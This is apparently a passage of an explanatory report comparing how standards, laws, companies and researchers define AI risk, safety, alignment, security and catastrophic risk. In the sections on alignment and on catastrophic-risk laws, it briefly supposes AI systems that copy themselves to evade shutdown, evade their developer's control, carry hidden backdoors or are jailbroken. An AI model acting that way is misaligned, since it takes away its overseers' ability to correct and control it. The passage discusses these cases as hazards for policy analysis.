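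The draft's scope also became clearer over time. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described the draft as covering possible impacts on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". The May 2026 version is limited to health, safety and fundamental rights, and states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It would cover the invented benefits tool. Because the Commission's request leaves out the Act's duties for general-purpose models, it would cover the invented model only if someone built that model into a high-risk system.

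As of December 2026, prEN 18228 is still a draft, and following it does not give a company any legal presumption. The Commission had wanted the standards by the end of August 2025. JTC 21 finished the text in December 2025 and submitted it in May 2026 for the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a public consultation that ran until 11 November. iTeh gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, about a month after the Commission's 2025 request is due to expire.

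The rest could go quickly or slowly. CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed that, temporarily, if the enquiry on an AI standard goes well, they will skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version. But the companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, failed its first enquiry and drew 1,288 comments. It was approved only in June 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Companies have some extra time because the EU amended the Act in 2026. The duties for high-risk systems such as benefits tools now start on 2 December 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

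### Disagreements without the word "risk"

To see which of these differences are merely verbal, apply Chalmers's test and bar "risk", along with "danger", "hazard" and "safe".

Suppose the company's risk manager, who follows ISO 31000, expects the tool to cost the company €20 million a year, and a safety engineer expects it to deprive 10,000 people of benefits they are entitled to. Both estimates can be true, and each person can accept the other's. If they disagree about nothing else, their dispute was only about what "risk" means.

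The choice between ISO/IEC 42001 and a European standard was about more than wording. A company that already follows 42001 would save money if this were enough to comply with the Act. The question, stated without the word "risk", is whose losses a company must look for and reduce before it sells a product. The EU's lawmakers have answered that question for high-risk systems. ISO 31000 does not give a rival answer, because it was not written to settle what companies owe the public.

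A safety engineer and an alignment researcher could agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about which risk to reduce. Suppose €1 million would halve either the tool's error rate or the model's chance of disaster. The first option would spare about 5,000 people a wrong refusal every year, while the second would save 50 lives a year on average, but most likely none at all. They could not settle which is the better use of the money by agreeing on a definition of risk.

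In practice, they would probably disagree about the figures as well. The agency can check the 2% by having staff review a sample of past decisions. The 1 in 10,000 is much harder to check. If it is correct, there is a 99.5% chance that the model will kill nobody in 50 years, so even 50 years without a death would do little to show whether the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or zero. This dispute is about facts and about how far to trust indirect evidence.

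The lawyer also still disagrees with the engineer. Even if the tool saved the agency a lot of money and paid most people sooner, the lawyer could hold that these benefits do not justify leaving someone destitute.

Agreement about risk can also be merely verbal. The risk manager and a regulator might both sign a statement that the company has greatly reduced the risks of its benefits tool. The manager is thinking of the new contract, while the regulator assumes that fewer people are losing their benefits.

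## Safety, alignment and security

Safety engineers define safety in terms of risk, so a regulator and a company that mean different things by "risk" can also mean different things by "safe". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) takes its definition of safety from Guide 51, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Traditionally, this means the risk of harm to people's health, to property or to the environment.

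A system can therefore be safe in this sense and still hurt people, as long as it does so rarely enough. The acceptable rate of harm is a value judgement, and it differs between industries. Safety also depends on where people use a system and for what purpose. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets in snow. Khlaaf points out that aviation regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying aircraft in general. An engineer who hears that a general-purpose AI model is safe will want to know which uses that claim covers.

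### How "safety" widened

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who talk about AI have stretched the word "safety" well beyond this definition. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that the meanings of words for harm tend to expand. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a more powerful child. Psychologists later applied it to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and to new kinds of behaviour and new settings, such as shunning a colleague or harassing someone online, which he calls horizontal creep.

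"Safety" has expanded to cover new kinds of harm (horizontal creep), including injustice and human extinction. Before it was renamed, Britain's AI Safety Institute listed biased outputs and "systemic discrimination" as relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, wanted the government to include poor working conditions in the AI supply chain as well. The term has also expanded to cover less severe harms (vertical creep). Older safety assessments considered trauma and other severe psychological injuries, while some researchers now want to test whether a chatbot uses offensive language or harms its users' emotional wellbeing.

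Extinction fits this account less well than the other examples. An AI system that killed everyone would harm human health on any definition, including the engineers' own. Fearnley and Habli reply that people who worry about extinction also worry about humanity losing its capacity to shape its future, which is a new kind of harm. But the deaths alone would surely make it a safety matter. Engineers are just not used to assessing such a disaster without accident records or a stated context of use.

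It is also doubtful that alignment researchers broadened the engineers' word. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* traces their use of it to discussions of superintelligence that began around the mid-2000s, so two communities may have used the same word for different things. Fearnley and Habli rely on quotations instead of counting uses over time, so they show that the wider senses exist but not how common those senses have become.

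They describe benefits and drawbacks of widening the meaning of "safety", but don't say whether it is good or bad overall. One benefit is that developers who consider many harms together can see how one makes another worse. Another is that developers have to be more explicit when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry invented the practice more than sixty years ago. If "safety" can refer to anything from burns to unfair loan decisions, a developer has to state which harms the safety case covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

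Khlaaf and Myers West think the opposite is happening, and that AI companies have adopted the name "safety case" without the method. They cite a proposed argument that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", which does not specify how large that is or what chance of it would be tolerable. A defence official who hears the term "safety case" may assume that the model meets established military standards. Both pairs of researchers want safety cases to be explicit, but they disagree about whether a wider concept encourages that. People could test this by reading the safety cases that companies publish.

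The problems that Fearnley and Habli describe come mostly from making "safety" cover too much. The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency for safety at work also had to prevent discrimination and find a way to retain laid-off workers. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley Declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague word also makes "safetywashing" easier, where a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. Researchers have also quarrelled over the broader meaning. Some resent the inclusion of injustice, while others don't want to belong to a field that people associate with extinction.

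### Which research counts as AI safety

Part of that disagreement is about what a research field covers, not whether any particular system is safe. A study of car brakes is safety research even if it finds that the brakes are dangerous.

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, and colleagues gave an early, fairly narrow answer in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They concentrated on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. One problem they described was how a system that learns by trial and error can explore without trying something disastrous. Machine learning researchers could work on this with the systems they already had, and the paper did much to set the field's early technical agenda.

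Khlaaf objects that many hazards involve no accident, because they come from systems that do exactly what their specifications require. A debt-collection program might work as specified and still drive people into poverty. A focus on accidents also does not cover deliberate misuse by criminals, which Amodei and colleagues left mainly to the field of security. Their focus worked better as a research agenda than it would as a full definition of safety.

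The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the broadest definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI. They think many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal in practice. Some researchers restrict the field to catastrophes, and others treat it as a branch of safety engineering.

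Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that this is a dispute over usage. They ask what "AI safety" should mean, and judge each answer by whether it explains what existing research in the field has in common and whether it would help to reduce harm. Restricting the field to catastrophes does badly on the first test, because most technical methods are not specific to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained such material. Restricting the field to engineering would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent systems would tend to seek power.

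On the second test, they argue that a field that chooses projects on merit will prevent more harm than one that rules out some harms in advance. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their definition still excludes some work, such as research on how AI could improve political representation, because that research aims to do good rather than prevent harm.

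Some may worry that such a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't. Their answer assumes that people can agree on how much harm each project would prevent, but alignment and fairness researchers disagree about this. A single field would need a way to settle that disagreement before it could choose projects on merit.

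A more basic objection is that fields can divide the work between them. Cancer researchers don't cause more deaths by leaving heart disease to cardiologists. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reply that AI safety has unusual influence over funding and policy, so the people it leaves out lose money and access to politicians. If so, the case for a broad field depends on how funders and governments behave, and they could spread money and access more widely without redefining the field.

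Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also argue for a broad field, but they start from what researchers have published. In November 2023 they searched two databases for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers connected to 11 influential ones. They read the resulting 2,783 candidates, kept 383, and sorted these by the type of risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups was about noisy data and unusual inputs. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, including work on whether a system would let people correct it, a classic question in alignment.

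They conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering practice. They warn that defining the field by extinction risk could exclude people who do useful work, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn those who doubt the extinction arguments against safety measures in general.

The review's method makes a broad result likely, however. A search for "robust" will find many papers about noisy data. Keeping only papers with a clear safety motive helps, but the review left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and included preprints only through the 11 influential papers. It acknowledges that it may have missed important work. The review shows that there is plenty of research on everyday safety problems, but it can't show how much of the whole field is about extinction, and even a complete count would not settle what the field should study next.

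### Why some safety engineers reject "alignment"

Khlaaf objects that alignment itself is a system requirement and not a safety property. She illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement describes what the designers want the car to do, such as move into the correct lane before a turn. To protect other people during that manoeuvre, a safety engineer would add that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force anyone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared.

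Khlaaf places alignment under the first rule because it is about making a system do what people intend or value. A company that shows its model behaves as intended has not yet looked for the harm its intentions could cause. It still needs to look even if its intentions are good, because complex systems can fail in ways nobody expected.

Khlaaf and Myers West take this further and accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning they replace established methods with vaguer ones of their own. One of their concerns is who decides how much risk is tolerable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. But he also held that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and leave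 society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risks and decide which to accept.

An alignment researcher could accept all this and still regard misalignment as a hazard. If an engineer thought an AI system might copy itself to another computer to avoid being shut down, and that this could hurt people, the engineer would add it to the list of hazards. "The system must not evade shutdown" would then become a safety requirement, like the rule about lanes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that traditional safety engineers have never had to deal with anything like an autonomous AI agent, so their existing lists of hazards may be incomplete.

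Khlaaf's distinction between what designers want and what protects other people works well against a company that treats obedience as proof of safety, but less well against research on a particular hazard that misalignment could cause. Khlaaf and Myers West call such hazards speculative. That judgment depends on the evidence and could change, but the distinction would still hold.

### What people mean by "aligned"

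People use "alignment" for three different things: following the user's intentions, having good values, and producing a good outcome. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to write a letter persuading his elderly mother to leave him her house instead of dividing it among her children. An assistant that does what he intends will write the most persuasive letter it can. An assistant with good values might refuse, or suggest that the mother talk to her own lawyer. Whether the outcome is good also depends on what the mother, the lawyer and the other children do.

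In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, a researcher who works on preventing AI from causing human extinction, distinguishes "intent alignment" from "value alignment". He describes value alignment as acting in accordance with "my values", so what counts as aligned can differ from person to person. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, instead calls an AI system misaligned if it has not absorbed society's consensus on ethics. If a user is selfish, an assistant that shares the user's values would be value-aligned in Krueger's sense but misaligned in Deepak P's.

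According to Krueger, researchers coined the term "alignment" for the problem of building an AI system that people could safely trust to act on their behalf. Alignment became a practical concern with GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 could translate fruit names into French when given the start of a list of translations to continue, but it did not reliably follow instructions. The extra training that turned such models into useful products also became known as alignment. Krueger thinks this blurred an important difference between getting a model to do what people want and getting it to *want* to. A model can fail to do what people want just because it doesn't know how.

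Krueger's main complaint is that people who worry about extinction often treat solving alignment as the same thing as preventing extinction. One gap is assurance, since a model may seem aligned without anyone being able to verify it, and today's methods may stop working on much more capable systems. Another is that alignment leaves open whose intentions the systems will follow. Even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly, a small group could use its systems to seize power, or companies could gradually come to run the world for profit at everyone else's expense.

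Someone who defines alignment by its outcome could accept every one of these dangers and call them unsolved parts of alignment. The dispute would then be about how to use the word, and Krueger has the better argument, because almost anyone who works on AI can claim to be helping to produce a good outcome. A stronger objection is that a system with truly good values might refuse to help with a coup, so value alignment could remove more of the danger than Krueger allows. Krueger expects competition to influence which values companies build into their systems more than ethics does. This disagreement is about how companies behave, so a better definition of alignment would not settle it.

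Khlaaf and Krueger could both agree with the statement "alignment is not enough for safety" but mean different things by it. Khlaaf would mean that a system that does what its designers intended may still pose an intolerable risk to the people around it. Krueger would mean that humanity might not survive even if engineers learned to control what AI systems aim for. They could therefore recommend quite different research.

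### Accidents, attackers and the nation

The usual way to separate safety from security is to ask whether anyone means harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* explains this with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. As a safety measure, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise has altered the message, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But an attacker could change the message and calculate a new checksum. To prevent this, Alice needs a security measure, a code that nobody can produce without a secret key she shares with Bob.

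Safety and security also call for different reasoning. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker who knows how to trigger a one-in-a-million failure may be able to cause it every time. Safety engineers can often estimate accident rates from past data. Attackers look for the weakest point and change their methods, so such data helps security researchers less, and they tend to plan for the worst case.

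Qi and colleagues also separate safety from security by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to the world, while security concerns harm that malicious people do to the system. This test usually gives the same result as asking about intent, but not always. Suppose a would-be poisoner asks a chatbot for a recipe and gets one. The poisoner's intent makes this look like a security problem, but the direction of the harm makes it a safety problem, because nobody has attacked the chatbot and the harm goes from the system to the world. The International AI Safety Report also puts this case under safety, which it takes to include preventing malicious use.

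Suppose the chatbot refuses and the poisoner tricks it into answering, which people call a jailbreak. Some critics say jailbreaks hardly matter because the instructions are too crude to be dangerous. Many security researchers would say that a safeguard has failed, even if the recipe is useless. The two sides can agree about the recipe, and their real disagreement may be about whether studying broken safeguards on today's models will help protect more dangerous ones later, as Qi and colleagues expect.

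Confusion between "safety" and "security" could leave a gap in the law. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for rules on "AI safety" and assume these will cover attacks. The officials who write the rules are used to fields such as nuclear power, where safety and security have separate treaties, so their rules cover only accidents, even though everyone agreed to make AI safe. Research funding can have the same gap. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries.

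Governments also use "security" to mean protecting the country. A national security official may worry about a model that helps someone build a weapon, even if nobody has hacked, stolen or tampered with it. The same official may be happy for a hostile country's AI systems to be easy to attack. A security researcher who wants every system to be hard to break into has a different aim, though both would say they work on AI security.

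Some languages use one everyday word for both safety and security, such as *Sicherheit* in German and *anquan* in Chinese. Specialists can add a qualifier. German engineers, for example, say functional *Sicherheit* for safety and information *Sicherheit* for security. Without a qualifier, *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* could mean either an AI safety institute or an AI security institute. In English, a government can signal a change of direction by replacing one word with the other, as the British government did in February 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

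### Two institutes change their names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would have a new team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

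Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fit the priorities the team had always had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said it had focused on security from the start. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, however, reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech in favour of cybersecurity and crime.

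Both accounts may be partly right. The institute's earlier description of its work, which Fearnley and Habli quote, covered biased outputs and discrimination, so its stated remit narrowed. But its staff may have done little on those subjects before the change. Comparing the tests they published before and after February 2025 would be a better guide to whether its work changed than either name.

Alignment researchers lost much less from the change than fairness researchers did. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that bias was a matter for other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The institute's first grant fund after the change offered up to £200,000 per project, and its aims included human oversight and control of highly capable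 systems, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that fits both its old and new names.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it to test AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center must also look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The statement mentions neither fairness nor loss of control. The word "demonstrable" could matter as much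 as the removal of "safety" from the name, since much of the case for preparing against loss of control relies on indirect evidence about future systems.

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a shift towards the commercial potential of AI, with some safety evaluation continuing. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Brad Carson, head of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness.

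Carson and Carvao could accept the same list of tasks, but they differ over what matters more in it. Carson stresses that the government will go on testing models for serious dangers, while Carvao stresses what the government now wants the centre to achieve. The list supports both points, because the centre no longer only tests models but also has to argue against foreign regulation.

Khlaaf and Myers West object to putting security before safety. They quote the US vice-president, JD Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" and said that the way to win at AI was to build things such as reliable power plants. They reply that the purpose of safety engineering was to make things like power plants reliable. They also argue that unsafe systems weaken national security, because an army that adopts an unreliable AI model gives its enemies new ways to attack it. Vance could say that he was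 dismissing a different kind of safety, focused on hypothetical dangers. Khlaaf and Myers West would partly agree, since they blame AI safety organisations for giving the word that meaning.

### One chatbot under every definition

Suppose a hospital's chatbot refuses every request for help with weapons or other dangerous activities. When patients describe the signs of a heart attack, it tells 98 out of 100 to call an ambulance, but only 90 out of 100 among patients from one ethnic group.

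| What the word means | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as freedom from intolerable risk in a stated use | Probably unsafe | A decision that 10 missed emergencies in 100 are tolerable |
| Safety as the absence of accidents caused by poor design | Unsafe | Evidence that someone intended the difference |
| Safety as the prevention of any harm from AI | A safety problem | Evidence that the bad advice harms nobody |
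| Safety as the prevention of extinction | Not a safety problem | Evidence that the same fault would be disastrous in more capable systems |
| Alignment with the user's intentions | Unclear | Finding out whether the model could have given the right advice |
| Alignment with good values | Misaligned, by Deepak P's standard | A different view of whose values count |
| Alignment as a good outcome | Misaligned | Nurses who catch every mistake in time |
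| Security against attackers | Secure, as far as anyone knows | Evidence that someone tampered with the training data |
| Security of the nation | Not a security problem | Evidence that a hostile state is exploiting the fault |

The first verdict is uncertain because it depends on the miss rate the hospital will tolerate. If nurses on a telephone line also miss 10 heart attacks in 100, the hospital might decide that this rate is tolerable for everyone. The chatbot would then be safe for both groups in the engineers' sense, although it would still serve one of them worse. A fairness researcher who objected would have to argue that the inequality matters in itself, or that the hospital should not tolerate this rate for one group when the chatbot can achieve a lower one for the other.

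Whether the chatbot follows its users' intentions depends on why it fails. Perhaps these patients describe their symptoms in ways that were rare in the training data, and the model doesn't recognise a heart attack. In Krueger's terms, that is a lack of ability, not of alignment. But if the advice improves when researchers change only the patient's name, then the model can give the right advice and doesn't, which looks much more like misalignment. To Khlaaf the failure is a hazard in both cases, but the engineers who have to fix the chatbot need to know which problem it has.

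The patients may never find out that the chatbot would have given someone else a better answer, because each of them sees only their own. Deepak P makes this point about people whom an AI system rejects for a job because of their race or gender. They usually have to prove that it happened, but may not be able to see the evidence. The developer could truthfully advertise the chatbot as safe, aligned and secure, meaning that it refuses dangerous requests, follows instructions and resists hackers. The hospital would learn about the missed heart attacks only if it asked how often the chatbot fails to recognise an emergency, and for which patients.

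## Catastrophic, existential and systemic risk

California's law on advanced AI reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for a short list of disasters. If a hospital's chatbot missed so many heart attacks that hundreds of patients died, that would not qualify. Other lawmakers, companies and academics define the term differently, and some don't set a numerical threshold. When two people agree that AI poses catastrophic risks, one may be thinking of an event with 51 casualties and the other of the end of humanity.

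### Where the lines are

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or someone loses more than $1 billion of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does something on this list:

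- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53, but the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies SB 53's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the bill in 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the RAISE Act and SB 315, an Illinois law that covers the same risks, both take effect on 1 January 2027.

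AI companies have set a much higher threshold for themselves. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fitted its newest systems. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying it on 1 September. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and revised several times since, gave almost the same figures as examples of a catastrophe, but required that an AI model had directly caused the devastation.

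Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by three conditions, none of which sets a numerical threshold. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and customers that use the models.

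Academics had their own definitions long before these texts. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide. It includes an event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, and excludes one that kills 10,000 or costs $10 billion. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a good future.

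| Definition | Size of harm | Single incident? | Which causes count | Must it be permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property | Yes | The list above | No |
| RAISE Act, "catastrophic risk" (from 1 January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | Same as SB 53 | No |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | Mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself | No, but the company tracks only harm that is immediate or beyond remedy |
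| AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure, but a "significant impact" on the EU market | No | Anything specific to the most advanced capabilities | No, though permanence counts towards it |
| Global catastrophic risk | Somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion | No | Any | No |
| Existential risk | No figure | No | Any | Yes, and extinction always is |

The thresholds imply oddly different values for a casualty. If the financial and casualty thresholds in each definition are treated as equally bad, dividing one by the other values a casualty at $20 million for California, roughly $100 million for OpenAI and $1 million for Bostrom and Ćirković. None of them proposed these values, and a preference for round numbers probably explains most of the difference. But a company that took the figures literally would trade money against lives at very different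 rates depending on which text it followed.

Comparisons between the texts can also go wrong. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, contrasts the high American thresholds with a European list that includes a single death, violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. That list comes from the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which a developer has to report after it happens, not from its definition of systemic risk. The closest Californian term is "critical safety incident", which includes a single injury if it results from loss of control of a model. The European rules are still broader, since they cover rights and the environment, but the gap is smaller than comparing one death with 50 suggests.

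### Four cases

Suppose that AI contributes to each of these in turn:

- Attackers kill 60 people in a day.
- Welfare software wrongly refuses benefits, which contributes to 5,000 deaths over ten years.
- Someone steals $2 billion from a bank in one night.
- Over thirty years, machine-written text floods courts, newspapers and election campaigns until hardly anyone trusts them. No single event stands out.

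All these definitions except OpenAI's concern risks, so strictly the question is whether a developer who foresaw such an outcome would have foreseen a catastrophic, systemic or existential risk.

| Case | SB 53 and RAISE Act | OpenAI | AI Act | Global catastrophic risk | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths in a day | Yes, for some methods of attack | No | Yes, if advanced capabilities made it possible | No | No |
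| 5,000 deaths over ten years | No | Large enough, but probably not tracked | Unclear | No | No |
| $2 billion theft | Yes, if the model acted without supervision | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Slow decay | No | Probably not | Possibly | Depends on the damage | Only if permanent |

The attack counts in California if a frontier model gave the killers expert help with a nerve agent. If the model helped them plan a shooting, the attack doesn't count, even though 60 deaths is above the threshold of 50, because guns aren't on the law's list. The list is based partly on evidence, or at least on expert concern about biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, which the legislature mentions in its findings. The law also excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form without a foundation model, on the assumption that the model made no difference. Researchers can test that assumption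 by comparing how far novices get with a model and with a search engine.

The number 50 is harder to justify with evidence. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The attack, with its 60 deaths, would have fallen short of that unless it also seriously injured more than 40 others. It is hard to imagine a discovery about AI that would explain the difference between the drafts. The number reflects how much harm legislators thought would justify burdening a company. OpenAI openly makes a similar judgement, explaining in its footnote that it set a high bar to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

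The wrongful refusals contribute to more than 80 times as many deaths as the attack, but the Californian and New York laws exclude them. The refusals happen over ten years instead of in a single incident, though a lawyer might argue that one software fault is one incident, since neither law defines "incident". Refusing someone benefits also isn't on the list of causes. The software may not be a frontier model, which both laws define as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

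The single-incident rule is mostly a legal convenience. An attack has a date, a place and victims whom investigators can identify. Someone who dies after losing benefits may also have been ill, and nobody may be able to say whether the money would have saved them. Still, epidemiologists estimate how many people air pollution kills without being able to name them, and a legislature could accept similar estimates of deaths from lost benefits.

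Another reason was that California's legislature wanted to keep the law narrow. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, contrasts the law's focus with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. In a 2026 collection on legal definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology writes that the definition of a frontier model is narrow "on purpose". After the governor vetoed a more demanding bill, the new bill's sponsor wanted to regulate only the most advanced models of a few rich companies. A fairness researcher could accept that political reason and still argue that 5,000 deaths should be called "catastrophic".

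OpenAI's footnote would cover 5,000 deaths, because it doesn't require them to result from a single incident. However, the framework tracks a capability only if it also meets other conditions, including that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, whereas a welfare agency can stop wrongful refusals at any time, even if it does so much too late for some people. This priority is defensible, because a company should prepare for harms that it can't correct afterwards, but it relies on someone noticing and correcting the other harms.

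The theft counts in California only if the model broke into the bank and took the money without meaningful human supervision. If a gang supervised each step, it doesn't count, even though the bank loses the same $2 billion. A weapons attack can count even when a human carries it out, as long as the model gave expert help. One reason for the difference is that gangs can already rob banks without AI, while few people can make a nerve agent. That is a factual claim, and it becomes weaker if models help gangs carry out thefts they couldn't have managed before. Legislators may also have thought that criminal law already deals with thieves, but this is a weaker reason because it deals with poisoners too.

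Under New York's law, a cyberattack that cut the bank's market value by $2 billion but caused no other loss would not meet the threshold, because lost equity value does not count as lost property. This exclusion makes the law easier to apply, since share prices can fall for many reasons and recover within days. An investor who had to sell that week might still object to it, because a later recovery would not undo their loss.

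The slow decay involves no incident, no deaths and perhaps no lost property, so the American laws exclude it. Under the AI Act it could count as an effect on society as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to consider risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. Every signatory must also assess four specific systemic risks, which are large-scale harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Including such societal harms reflects a value judgment by Europe's lawmakers that a society can suffer serious harm even if nobody dies. Evidence would still have to show that advanced models caused the decay, rather than something else such as the collapse of local newspapers.

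### Why a statute needs a line

In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to METR. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Companies need to know beforehand what the law requires, and a court has to be able to decide whether they complied. Otherwise, a company could be penalized for a risk it honestly thought was too small to count.

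Researchers can work without a precise cut-off. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need for one, so they left everything between 10,000 and 10 million deaths undecided. A scientist can study a pandemic that kills 3 million people without knowing whether it is a global catastrophe, and there is no penalty if another scientist disagrees. A sharp line might even discourage research on disasters just below it.

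But a statute doesn't have to be equally precise throughout, and California's is most precise about who must comply. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations determines which developers the law covers, and most duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's copy of the law, California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. The legislature gave no such instructions for the definition of catastrophic risk.

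Before a disaster, a developer has to apply the 50-casualty line to a forecast, and nobody can foresee whether an attack would kill 49 people or 51. The developer's judgment therefore depends mostly on the words "foreseeable and material", which are vague. In practice, companies test what their models can do. OpenAI did not have to estimate casualties to class its model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. It chose that rating because, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The exact number matters more after a disaster, when people can count the victims.

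The EU has taken the same approach more openly. Its definition of systemic risk is vague, but it also has a precise rule that presumes a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. This rule is easy to apply but becomes outdated quickly. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

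### Does discrimination count as a systemic risk?

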